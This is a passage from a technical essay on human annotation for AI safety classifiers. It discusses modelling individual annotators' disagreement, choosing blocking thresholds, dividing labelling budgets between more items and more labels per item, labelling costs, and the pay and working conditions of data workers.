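| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| One model with 18 outputs | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 |
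| Shared model, separate final layers | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

*Precision* is the percentage of flagged posts that the majority of annotators had labelled hateful, and *recall* is the percentage of hateful posts that the model flagged. Separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on. The shared model with separate final layers had the best F1 score and took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 20 for the ordinary classifier.

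Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent. If different people judge two posts that contain the same insult, one post can be labelled hateful and the other not, even though every annotator was consistent. That is a plausible reason for the gain, but the gain is less clear than it appears from the F1 scores. The ordinary classifier caught 69% of the hateful posts, while the best design caught only 60%. Lowering the best design's threshold would catch more hateful posts but also cause more false alarms, so a fair comparison would need to try several thresholds.

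Results were mixed on a second dataset, of Reddit comments labeled for emotion. The shared model did better than the ordinary classifier on two of six emotions, or on four of six after the researchers removed annotators with fewer than about 1,000 labels. Most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

The predicted votes were more useful for flagging when the model was likely to be wrong. The researchers used the variance of the 18 predictions to measure how divided they were, with an even split giving the maximum of 0.25. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model was right about the majority vote and 0.170 when it was wrong. It also tracked human disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

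*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a classifier choose whose predicted votes count. The paper uses 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. To predict how a particular annotator would rate a comment, the model combines representations of the comment, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to, much as a film recommendation system predicts what a particular viewer will like. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and returns the verdict of the median jury.

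In the running example, suppose 70% of one half of the pool would object to the reply, and 10% of the other half would. On a jury with six seats for each half, the expected share of "unsafe" votes would be 40%. Giving ten of the twelve seats to the first half would raise that to 60% and most likely reverse the verdict. The annotators' opinions would be unchanged, and the person who allocated the seats could see that the allocation caused the difference.

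Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries for a toxicity classifier. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries drawn from the original dataset would have had, and this change altered 14% of the classifications. This shows how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new classifications were better. The jury classifier's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier, which is at a disadvantage here because it predicts the same rating for every juror. More impressively, the jury classifier also predicted the average rating better, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41.

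The weak point is the small amount of data on each juror. The 17,280 annotators had rated only about 31 comments each on average, so the predictions must rely heavily on the person's groups and on annotators who rated similarly. This makes it risky to treat a predicted vote as that person's own opinion.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent evidence from a competition on learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams predicted either the spread of votes on each item or each annotator's own label. The 2023 competition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensiveness, but the 2025 datasets were about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Of these, irony is probably the closest to toxicity, since both depend on how a reader takes a remark.

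The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's label, then added up the predictions to get the spread. One of these teams, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels and asked it to label new items the same way. This supports modelling individuals but doesn't show that it is necessary. On irony, a system that used no information about the annotators tied for first place at predicting the spread. Its developers had trained it directly to reduce the distance between predicted and actual votes.

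Predicting individual annotators' labels was also hard when there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, which had 506, the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. Systems did much better on a dataset where the same four people had labelled everything, cutting the error from 34.5% to 12.4%, but there they also used the annotators' written explanations, which few safety datasets contain. Annotators' earlier labels helped the winning system a great deal, but their demographic traits made almost no difference. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the tests did not measure how well the systems predict a new annotator's labels.

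*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes a possible compromise, which is to group annotators who tend to agree. Each group provides more labels to learn from than a single annotator does, and a minority with a shared view still gets a separate prediction.

### Blocking at a chosen threshold

A guard model still has to block a reply or let it through. If the model outputs 0.4 and the company blocks everything above 0.5, the reply goes through, just as it would with a majority vote, so keeping the votes separate may seem unnecessary.

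However, the company now has to choose the threshold, and may have good reasons to choose something other than 0.5. Suppose a share *p* of users would find a reply harmful, and the company considers each such harm *r* times as bad as needlessly blocking the reply for a user who would have been fine with it. Blocking is better when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the company should allow the reply in the example. If harm is four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the company should block it. Using a majority vote among many annotators sets the threshold at 50%, which assumes the two mistakes are equally bad even if nobody has considered whether they are.

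The threshold can then differ by harm and by user. A company might block possible encouragement of self-harm at 10% and swearing at 70%, or use lower thresholds in an app for children than in a tool for crime novelists. With a jury, the company also chooses whose objections count. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news site that reserves four of twelve jury seats for members of the group a story is about.

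Changing a threshold can raise precision but lower recall. Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for crime in their guard model after an early version flagged the subject too readily. On real user prompts, the smaller version's precision rose from 67% to 78%, and the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. But on a test made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, its recall dropped from 70% to 56%. The researchers attribute the whole change to the threshold, although a measure that summarises performance across all thresholds also fell slightly on that test.

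If developers don't choose a threshold for calling an item unsafe, the mix of training data can set one for them. Qwen found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a guard model more permissive. Some borderline items moved from "unsafe" to "safe", although nobody had decided that they were acceptable.

*FlexGuard* (2026) makes strictness adjustable in a different way, by training a guard model to give a risk score from 0 to 100. The training scores come from a language model that follows a written scoring guide, and the researchers adjust them to stay consistent with each source dataset's safe or unsafe label. The scores measure how severe the content is rather than how many people object to it. A company needs to know both, since a mild insult may offend 60% of readers while only 10% recognise a coded call for violence.

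That difference limits what soft labels can do. When recognising a harm takes specialist knowledge, a low share of objections mostly shows that few annotators had that knowledge, and lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for asking a specialist. An output of 0.4 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that people would be divided or that the model was trained on too few similar replies to predict their judgements.

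Some systems can do more than allow or block a message. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with divided predictions to human moderators, and Wróbel and colleagues designed their model so that a message about self-harm can lead to an offer of support instead of a block. A user in distress whose message scores 0.4 could then get help without the system classifying the message as safe or unsafe.

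## Dividing a budget between more items and more labels

A soft label based on 100 votes is far more precise than one based on three, but the 97 extra labels could have gone to 97 new items. A team that can afford 5,000 labels could put one on each of 5,000 items, five on each of 1,000, or 100 on each of 50. Researchers have recommended designs close to each extreme, largely because they wanted to measure different things.

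### Why one label is enough when items are free

Suppose a team wants to estimate how often annotators would call a chatbot's replies unsafe, averaged over all its replies. The estimate can be off because the sampled replies are unusually harmful or harmless, or because the people who judged them happened to be unusually strict or lenient. The *item variance*, σ_I², measures how much items differ in the share of people who would object. The *within-item variance*, σ_W², measures how much labels on the same item differ. With N random items and K independent labels on each, the variance of the average is

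Var = σ_I²/N + σ_W²/(NK)

More labels on the same items shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. If the team can afford B labels, then N = B/K and

Var = (Kσ_I² + σ_W²)/B

The variance of the estimate is smallest with one label per item (K = 1). If the variance between items equals the variance between labels on the same item, collecting five labels per item triples the estimate's variance, so the team would need 15,000 labels to match the precision of 5,000 items labeled once each.

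### When an item costs more than a label

Items are nearly free if a team can draw them from a large archive of posts. They are expensive if the team has to pay people to write attacks or search for a rare harm. If finding an item costs *a* and labelling it once costs *b*, a budget C buys C/(*a* + *b*K) items, and the variance becomes

Var = (σ_I² + σ_W²/K)(*a* + *b*K)/C

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on K. One, *b*Kσ_I², grows with K, and the other, *a*σ_W²/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

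K = √(*a*σ_W² / (*b*σ_I²))

With items at $8, labels at $0.50 and equal variances, the best K is √16 = 4. A budget of $10,000 gives these results:

| Labels per item | Items | Variance compared with the best design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,176 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 833 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 556 | 1.51 |

Any K from 2 to 8 labels per item gives a variance within 8% of the minimum, so rough cost estimates are good enough. The customary three to five labels work well here, but only because the items are expensive.

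A small pilot can provide an estimate of the variance ratio σ_W²/σ_I². When annotators choose between two labels, Krippendorff's alpha is roughly the item variance as a share of the total, so the ratio is about (1 − α)/α. The same approximation holds for Fleiss' kappa. Röttger and colleagues found a kappa of 0.20 when annotators gave their personal opinions and 0.78 when they followed detailed guidelines. At the prices above, these values imply about eight labels per item for personal opinions and two for detailed guidelines.

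The formula also suggests collecting more labels per item for rare harms than for common ones. OpenAI found hateful threats in about one in 5,900 random prompts. At that rate, the best K is about 77 if reading a prompt costs as much as labelling it and the variances are equal. If a targeted search finds one threat in every 20 prompts, the best K falls to between four and five.

### Questions that need more labels per item

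These formulas are for a single average over all items. If the team wants to know how opinion divides on each item, adding items doesn't help, because the error in an item's vote share depends only on K. When opinion is evenly split, an item needs about 96 labels for a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points.

Collecting more than one label per item also helps when comparing groups. Suppose a team has 5,000 labels and wants to know how much more often women than men object to an item. If men and women judge different items, differences between the items add to the error. If one man and one woman judge each of 2,500 items, those differences mostly cancel out. This halves the variance of the estimated gap if differences between items and differences between annotators contribute equally to it. Identifying which items men and women disagree on takes far more labels, because each item then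 needs a reliable estimate for each group.

The formulas also assume that labels on different items are independent, but one annotator usually judges many items, and a strict person tends to be strict on all of them. If the same K people judge every item, the variance is

Var = σ_I²/N + σ_A²/K + σ_R²/(NK)

where σ_A² measures how much annotators differ in strictness and σ_R² is the remaining variation. Adding items doesn't shrink the middle term. With B labels in total, the best K is now √(Bσ_A²/σ_I²). For 5,000 labels and an annotator variance one-tenth of the item variance, that is about 22 labels on each of roughly 220 items.

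However, the main problem with that design is that it has too few annotators. If 200 annotators each judged 25 different items, giving each of 5,000 items one label, the variance would be about a tenth as large. A team with many annotators can therefore keep K low. If a team has only five, labelling more items won't remove the leanings they share.

### Choosing the better of two models

Evaluations often compare models instead of estimating an average. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers, if items are free and the budget is large enough.

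In their model, each label matches the annotator pool's majority view with a probability *q* above 0.5. If one classifier is truly 10 points more accurate than another, labelling errors shrink the expected gap to 10 × (2*q* − 1) points. With *q* at 0.8, the gap is 6 points. A majority vote of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the gap to 7.9 points, or 1.32 times as much. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items instead reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. This is the larger improvement for any *q*, because three votes never widen the gap by more than a factor of 1.5.

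Dorner and Hardt's proof that one label per item is best covers comparisons with any odd number of votes. The proof applies only to sufficiently large budgets, but one label was also best for smaller budgets in a numerical search of nearly five billion combinations of settings. Within limits, the result still holds when the classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same items as the annotators.

Dorner and Hardt list three exceptions, all of which can matter for safety data. One applies when a team needs a classifier's actual accuracy, not just its rank. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would score 74% against labels that are right 80% of the time, if the errors are independent.

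Expensive items are another exception. If we extend their reasoning to include the price of an item, three labels per item beat one at *q* = 0.8 once an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. At $8 per item and $0.50 per label, seven labels per item would be best and five would be nearly as good.

The third is when labelling errors favour the worse classifier, for example because it trained on part of the test set and learned its labelling mistakes. A guard model trained on labels from the same annotator pool as the test set could have a similar advantage. Extra votes reduce that advantage if the errors are random, but not if most of the pool shares them.

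*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) also favours single labels, based on human ratings of machine translation. Thirteen professional translators rated the output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three people rating each translation. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and counted a pair as stable if every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in the other.

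For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. This is good evidence on whether to collect one rating or two, but Riley and colleagues couldn't test larger numbers because they had only three ratings per translation. They also caution that the result may not apply to less experienced raters. Their raters were professional translators following a shared error scheme, who have more in common with trained safety staff than with a diverse public.

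A translation study's strongest recommendation is to have the same person rate every system's translation of a document, which adds no cost. This made the rankings much more stable than assigning translations without restriction, and roughly doubled stability for English–German, because a harsh rater then penalises all the systems instead of mainly one. For a safety test, this would mean having the same annotator judge every chatbot's reply to a given prompt.

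### Why some tests need dozens of labels

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings that resembled those in seven real datasets. One simulated model gave answers with the same distribution as people's ratings, and another gave slightly distorted ones. They then looked for combinations of the number of items (N) and ratings per item (K) that would reveal a statistically significant difference.

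One of their scores was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and people's mean rating. With 1,000 items, a test using this score needed at least 25 labels per item, or 25,000 in total. They suggest that, for a fixed total number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item may make a test more sensitive.

A simplified example shows why this score needs so many ratings per item. Suppose people's ratings of an item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The better model's answers follow the same curve, and the worse model's answers are 0.2 higher on average. With one rating and one answer from each model, the expected error is 1.13 for the better model and 1.14 for the worse one, because random variation hides nearly all of the difference. With 100 ratings and 100 answers from each model, the expected errors are 0.11 and 0.21. Using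 100 times as many items with one rating each would leave a similar amount of random error, but the gap between the models would be only about a ninth as large.

Whether extra labels per item help depends on how the models are scored. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to the average of people's labels, more items with fewer labels each worked better. A small change in an item's average often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra labels on that item add little.

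The figure of 25 may also overstate how many human labels a test needs. These simulations use the same K for the number of answers collected from each model, and those answers are usually much cheaper than human labels. In the bell-curve example, half the noise comes from the model's answers, so collecting many more of them could roughly halve the number of human labels required.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that much smaller totals can be enough. On the most favourable score for each dataset tested, the total needed was no more than 1,000 labels, almost always with more than ten labels per item. The total also depends on how different the models are.

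Both sets of simulations treated labels on different items as independent. Pandita and colleagues later tracked annotators across items, so an annotator's strictness affected every item they judged. They compared the two approaches on the smaller part of DICES, where everyone judged every conversation. The better simulated model reproduced the crowd's labels, and the worse one had 30% or 20% of its responses randomly changed. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, and the best K for that budget.

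| Score and share of responses changed | Annotators not tracked | Annotators tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 30% | 5,000 labels, K = 40 | 5,000 labels, K = 40 |
| Mean absolute error, 30% | 1,000 labels, K = 40 | 1,000 labels, K = 100 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, 30% | 1,000 labels, K = 40 | 1,000 labels, K = 100 |
| Accuracy, 20% | 25,000 labels, K = 20 | Not significant with 50,000 |
| F1, 20% | 5,000 labels, K = 1 | 50,000 labels, K = 100 |
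| Mean absolute error, 20% | 1,000 labels, K = 80 | 2,500 labels, K = 100 |

Here, mean absolute error and the Jensen–Shannon distance both compare a model's full spread of answers with the crowd's. When 30% of the responses were changed, tracking annotators raised the best K from 40 to 100 for these two scores but left it at 40 for accuracy. The true best value for these two scores could be higher, because the researchers tried no K above 100. Above 10 they tested only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the best values are approximate.

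The results are good evidence that ignoring annotators' leanings makes a test look more sensitive than it is. They are weaker evidence that a real test should use 100 labels per item, because a budget of 1,000 labels would cover only ten conversations. Ten conversations could hardly represent DICES's five harm categories, let alone a list of 55 subcategories.

Ten conversations are enough in the simulation because the random changes affect responses across all items. Real chatbots often fail on particular kinds of prompt. If one chatbot is worse than another on only 2% of prompts, a random sample of ten would include none of those prompts about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82).

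Much of Dorner and Hardt's conflict with Homan and colleagues probably comes from how each paper models the difference between classifiers. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers differ only on items that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so a test needs many items to find enough of them. Homan and colleagues spread the difference across the whole dataset, which makes it more useful to collect more labels per item.

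The type of data also matters. When Pandita and colleagues tracked annotators in batches of 20 social media comments, the best number of labels per item (K) for accuracy stayed at one, but the budget needed rose from 500 labels to 2,500. For a test that marks cheap items right or wrong, a sensible starting point is one label per item, with the labels spread across many annotators. A test of whether a model predicts divided opinion needs dozens of labels per item and enough items to cover the relevant harms.

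### Training with more labels per item

These results may not apply to training, because a classifier can learn from many similar items at once, so random errors in single labels may partly cancel out. Dorner and Hardt's summary of older research describes mixed findings. A 2008 study found that repeated labels helped some decision trees when labels were very noisy, while a 2014 study found that the better choice depended on the task and training settings. A 2021 study of language models with realistic label errors found that new items were more useful than repeated labels.

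Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, trained five language models on three collections of short reasoning problems. Each problem had about 100 labels, and they varied the number used per problem from 1 to 100 while keeping the problems the same. The difference between a model's best and worst accuracy averaged about 18 percentage points on one collection, 11 on another and 3 on the last. On the last collection, two models did best with three labels per problem.

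Part of the apparent improvement probably came from less noisy test labels. Kadasi and Singh used K labels per item to set the correct answers in the test set as well as to train the model, so a model trained on one label per item was graded against noisier answers than a model trained on 100. Using the same test labels for every model would have shown how much of the improvement came from training.

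*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows more clearly when extra labels stop helping. Kohli used the two collections where accuracy had varied most, both labelled for whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained models on soft labels based on 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 votes per item, then scored them against all 100 labels.

About ten votes per item gave 87–95% of the improvement over majority labels in predicting each item's vote shares. The model needed 20 to 50 votes per item to learn most of what it could about which items divide people. With all 100 votes, its uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.64, up from 0.49 with majority labels. Accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.8%, which was not statistically significant. A team that cares only about the majority verdict would therefore have gained little from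 the extra votes.

Kohli also tested a free substitute called *label smoothing*, which adds the same amount of doubt to every majority label. It improved the predicted vote shares but didn't help the model identify divisive items, because it treated clear and ambiguous items alike. An exploratory test on the larger part of DICES suggested that the useful number of votes depends on the score used, though Kohli doesn't expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other tasks.

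Both studies kept the number of items fixed, so neither shows how to divide a budget. Putting 100 labels on each of the 2,179 items in Kohli's training set takes 217,900 labels, enough to cover 21,790 items with ten labels each. Most scores changed little after ten votes, so the larger set seems better unless items are expensive or the team needs to rank them by disagreement.

A team can also buy better labels instead of more labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares high-quality labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents each.

 

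*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* compares ways to divide a budget between weak and good labels, averaging results over five binary classification tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. The prices were arbitrary, so these cut-offs won't apply to safety labels, but the pattern is plausible. A small budget buys too few good labels to train on, while a large one buys enough that adding weak labels mostly adds errors.

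### Extra labels only for disputed items

The number of annotators can vary by item. If two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority, so a team can ask a third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as asking three people every time. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the first two agree on 68% of items, and the average number of labels per item falls from 3 to 2.32. The average saving is at least a sixth, because even on an evenly divided item two people agree half the time.

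Dorner and Hardt suggest that this kind of rule could make repeated labels more competitive for comparing classifiers, but it probably isn't enough when items are free. At 80% accuracy, an item labelled by a majority of three is worth about 1.74 single-label items (1.32²) but costs 2.32 labels on average. The same calculation favours single labels at every accuracy above 50%. The rule is more useful when items are expensive or the team needs a reliable verdict on each one.

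*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more flexible method, which stops collecting labels on an image once the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. In simulations with 15,000 labels and ten labellers, the method covered about 50% more images for the same budget with more accurate labellers, and about 23% more with less accurate ones.

The simulated labellers disagreed only by mistake, and such a rule can fail when annotators sincerely disagree. Suppose the software assumes that annotators are right 80% of the time and stops at 99% confidence, which requires one label to lead the other by four votes. An item that fits this assumption takes between six and seven labels on average. An item that divides people evenly takes an average of 16, and the software then reports more than 99% confidence in a verdict decided by chance. Limiting the number of labels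 per item, and putting items that reach the limit in a separate category, would avoid this.

*Active learning* uses a model to choose what to label next. Each round of *ActiveLab* (2023) starts by estimating the best label for every item that already has at least one label. The method then scores labelled and unlabelled items together, so its top priorities can include both another label for an old item and a first label for a new one. The team doesn't have to fix K, the number of labels per item, in advance.

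Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more annotators to comments that are likely to divide people. Their predictions from text were weakest for the most divisive comments, so it is probably safer to collect two or three labels per comment first and use those to decide which comments get more. This also misses many disputed items. For example, if 40% of the pool would object to a reply, the first two annotators will agree about it 52% of the time.

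Collecting extra labels only after a split also distorts the vote shares. Suppose a dataset has many replies, and 20% of annotators would call each one unsafe. Two annotators will both call a reply safe 64% of the time, both call it unsafe 4% of the time, and disagree 32% of the time. If the team collects eight more labels after each disagreement, an average of 26% of the labels on those replies will be "unsafe". The average share across all the replies is then 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.26, or about 12%, instead of 20%.

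Collecting more labels when the first two disagree would not fix this error, because it comes from stopping early on replies where two people happened to agree. The team can still get an unbiased overall average from the first two labels on each reply if it records the order in which labels arrived. For soft labels, it is safer to give every reply the same number of votes, or to choose replies for extra votes at random.

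A team can also choose whom to ask next. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* argues that when there is no single right answer, choosing the annotator is as important as choosing the item. If the first two labels on a post about a religious minority came from outsiders, a label from a member of that minority may add more information than one from a third outsider. This only works if the pool includes enough such people. The team again has to correct for how it chose annotators before using their labels to estimate public opinion.

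## What human labels cost and who bears the cost

The budget examples above assumed that a label costs $0.50, which is close to what Rastogi and colleagues paid for DIVE. Each annotator received $22.50 for judging about 50 AI-generated images, or $0.45 per judgement. With 23 to 25 people in each of DIVE's 30 groups, annotators' pay came to roughly $16,000, or $16 for each of the 1,000 images. That is affordable for a test set of this size, but a training set of 30,000 images would cost about $480,000 with the same number of judgements per image.

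### What goes into the bill

The cost of having people label a dataset is roughly:

cost = (1 + *f*) × *NKtw*/60 + recruitment + training + audits + relabelling

*N* is the number of items, *K* the number of labels per item, *t* the minutes each label takes, *w* the hourly wage and *f* the recruitment platform's fee as a share of wages. Suppose a team wants three labels on each of 10,000 items, at one minute per label, $15 an hour and a 30% fee. All the figures in this example are invented.

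| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling wages | 500 hours at $15 | $7,500 |
| Platform fee | 30% of labelling wages | $2,250 |
| Recruitment | 90 people take a paid half-hour test for 30 places | $675 |
| Training | Six hours for each of 30 annotators | $2,700 |
| Audits | An expert at $30 an hour spends two minutes on each of 1,000 items | $1,000 |
| Relabelling | A policy change affects a tenth of the items | $975 |
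| Total | | $15,100 |

Labelling wages make up half of this bill. Doubling the labels per item would raise the total by about 71% rather than 100%, because the team wouldn't have to recruit and train anyone new.

Dividing the same work among more people costs much more if they all need training. With 50 items per person, as in DIVE, the team would need 600 annotators, and giving each of them six hours of training would cost $54,000. A large, varied pool is therefore easiest to afford when annotators give their own views and need little instruction. If they have to apply a detailed policy, it makes more sense to train a small group who will stay long enough to justify the expense.

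Relabelling would cost $975 if annotators recorded the guideline behind each label. Without that record, the team may have to relabel everything, which would cost $9,750.

A slow annotation task can cost more than a larger, faster one. The smaller part of DICES has 43,050 judgements at a median of two minutes each, or about 1,435 hours of work. Aroyo and colleagues don't report what they paid annotators, and their consent form calls the payment an incentive that "is not compensation". At $15 an hour, the work would cost about $21,500, or $61.50 per conversation. DIVE's annotators earned about $36 an hour, based on an average session of 37 minutes, and at that rate the DICES judgements would cost about $52,000.

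### Languages, subcategories and specialists

These costs grow with the number of harms a dataset covers. The table shows the labelling wages for a team that wants 500 examples in each of 55 subcategories of harm, again at one minute per label. It excludes the cost of finding the examples.

| Design | Labels | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One language, three labels per item, $15 an hour | 82,500 | $20,625 |
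| The same in 13 languages | 1,072,500 | $268,125 |
| 13 languages, with specialists at $50 an hour | 1,072,500 | $893,750 |
| 13 languages, 20 labels per item, $15 an hour | 7,150,000 | $1,787,500 |

A team can avoid much of this cost by using specialists only where they know something that other annotators don't. If five of the 55 subcategories need specialists, the bill for 13 languages rises from $268,125 to $325,000. The team can likewise use large panels only for items where it needs to know how opinion is divided.

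The human check on *BabelSafe*, a multilingual benchmark that five language models labelled, had a smaller budget. The researchers took 20 items of each of four types in each of 13 language settings and had ten people judge each item, for a total of 10,400 judgements. Annotators, who earned $12 an hour, saw the relevant safety rule and decided whether the item broke it.

The paper doesn't report how long the task took, so the total cost is unknown. If each judgement took one minute, the total would be about $2,100 before fees. At that rate, ten human labels on each of the 51,000 items would cost about $102,000, which is probably one reason the researchers used models to label the items and people to check the labels.

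On average, 81.6% of the individual human judgements matched the dataset's labels. The figure was 88.1% for the simplest prompts but 72.6% for chatbot replies, which the researchers had written to fall near the boundary of a rule. The majority view of the ten annotators on each reply matched the label 82.7% of the time, with ties counted as failures. These results probably make the dataset look better than it is, because the researchers had already dropped every item on which fewer than four of the five models agreed.

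The check is also too small to compare languages. Agreement on replies ranged from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese, but with 20 replies per language, a single reply accounts for five percentage points. To find out whether its Italian labels were worse, a team would need several times as many items, and adding annotators per item wouldn't solve the problem.

### Hours that annotators don't get paid for

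The example budget includes pay for the annotators' screening test and training. Commercial labelling companies often do not pay for such work, which lowers the price of a label by shifting part of the cost to the annotator.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, conducted the study. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

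An annotator with the median wage of $15 an hour and the median 29 paid hours earns $435 a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting reduce the real wage to $11.76 an hour. The company that bought the labels still sees a rate of $15, so a dataset's documentation could report that figure truthfully and still mislead readers about what annotators earned.

Unpaid training has the same effect. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker called John told AlgorithmWatch that he had spent about 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training over three months. The unpaid hours took his earnings below the national minimum wage. He had also prepared for a project that never happened.

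Conditions in Kenya, a major centre for this work, seem to be harder. For *Life After Meta* (2026), WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, anonymously surveyed 57 data workers. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) from their main platform or employer, and women about 21,800. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living and work expenses. Women worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

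All 57 respondents answered voluntarily, just after more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract with the outsourcing company Sama. WageIndicator acknowledges that the layoffs may have influenced the answers, particularly the finding that nine in ten were worried about their future. Using a larger questionnaire of 134 Kenyan data workers, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) also reports low wages, as well as a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic content.

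Unions and workers' associations probably reach workers with grievances more easily than other workers, so none of these surveys gives a reliable average for the industry. The surveys are better evidence that unpaid time is common, because respondents in two very different countries describe it. They cover data work in general, including search ratings and photo tagging, so they don't show what people earn for labelling harmful content.

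### Two markets for human judgement

Some people who train AI systems earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, programmers, bankers and other professionals, though the work is insecure. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily summary of advertised pay, listed rates from $24 to $300 an hour across platforms for work in law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026. These advertised rates are for US residents and don't show how many hours of work a person will get.

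Companies commonly pay much less for work they consider unskilled. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 cents per task. It also mentions expert work at $30 to $50 an hour on Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI.

Recognising ordinary abuse takes no professional licence, so platforms can hire from a very large pool of people, and the unpleasantness of the material doesn't seem to raise pay much. In *BabelSafe*, native speakers received $12 an hour to judge whether items broke a safety rule, while legal professionals received $30 an hour to check that the rules matched the underlying regulations. The legal professionals were paid more because their knowledge is scarcer, and a chemist who judges whether a reply would help someone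 make a weapon could presumably charge a higher rate too.

DIVE's annotators earned $36 an hour, which shows that labelling harmful content doesn't have to be badly paid. However, Rastogi and colleagues needed less than an hour from each annotator, all of them in the United States or the United Kingdom. A company that buys thousands of hours has a much stronger reason to look for cheaper labour.

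### Pay and the quality of labels

Higher pay could improve labels by motivating annotators to take more care or by attracting and keeping better annotators. An experiment that randomly assigns pay rates after people have accepted a job measures only the first effect. To measure the second, researchers would have to advertise the same job at different rates and compare everyone who applied.

The American survey gives indirect evidence that working conditions affect accuracy. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training for them. But these are workers' own impressions of their accuracy, and a company could double wages without changing its time limits or instructions.

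Comparing finished datasets is even less informative. Rastogi and colleagues excluded some of DIVE's annotators despite paying well, and Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of theirs. But the two teams used different checks, and stricter checks would make well-paid annotators look careless.

How annotators are paid may matter as much as the amount. DIVE paid a fixed sum, so someone who finished in 20 minutes instead of 37 earned the equivalent of $67.50 an hour. Even a generous fixed fee rewards rushing, which is presumably why the researchers looked closely at very short sessions. Hourly pay removes that incentive but rewards working slowly, and a bonus for matching other annotators penalizes those who honestly disagree.

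A team can calculate how much more it could pay a more accurate annotator. If each item has a right answer, one annotator who finds it 90% of the time can replace a majority vote of three who each find it 80% of the time, so the team could pay that person up to three times as much per label without spending more on wages. This calculation doesn't apply when the team wants to sample people's opinions.

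### What harmful material does to annotators

Using one careful annotator instead of three also means fewer people have to see each item. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, told AFP that training an AI system on crime-scene photographs required labellers to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them. He said they had no mental health support.

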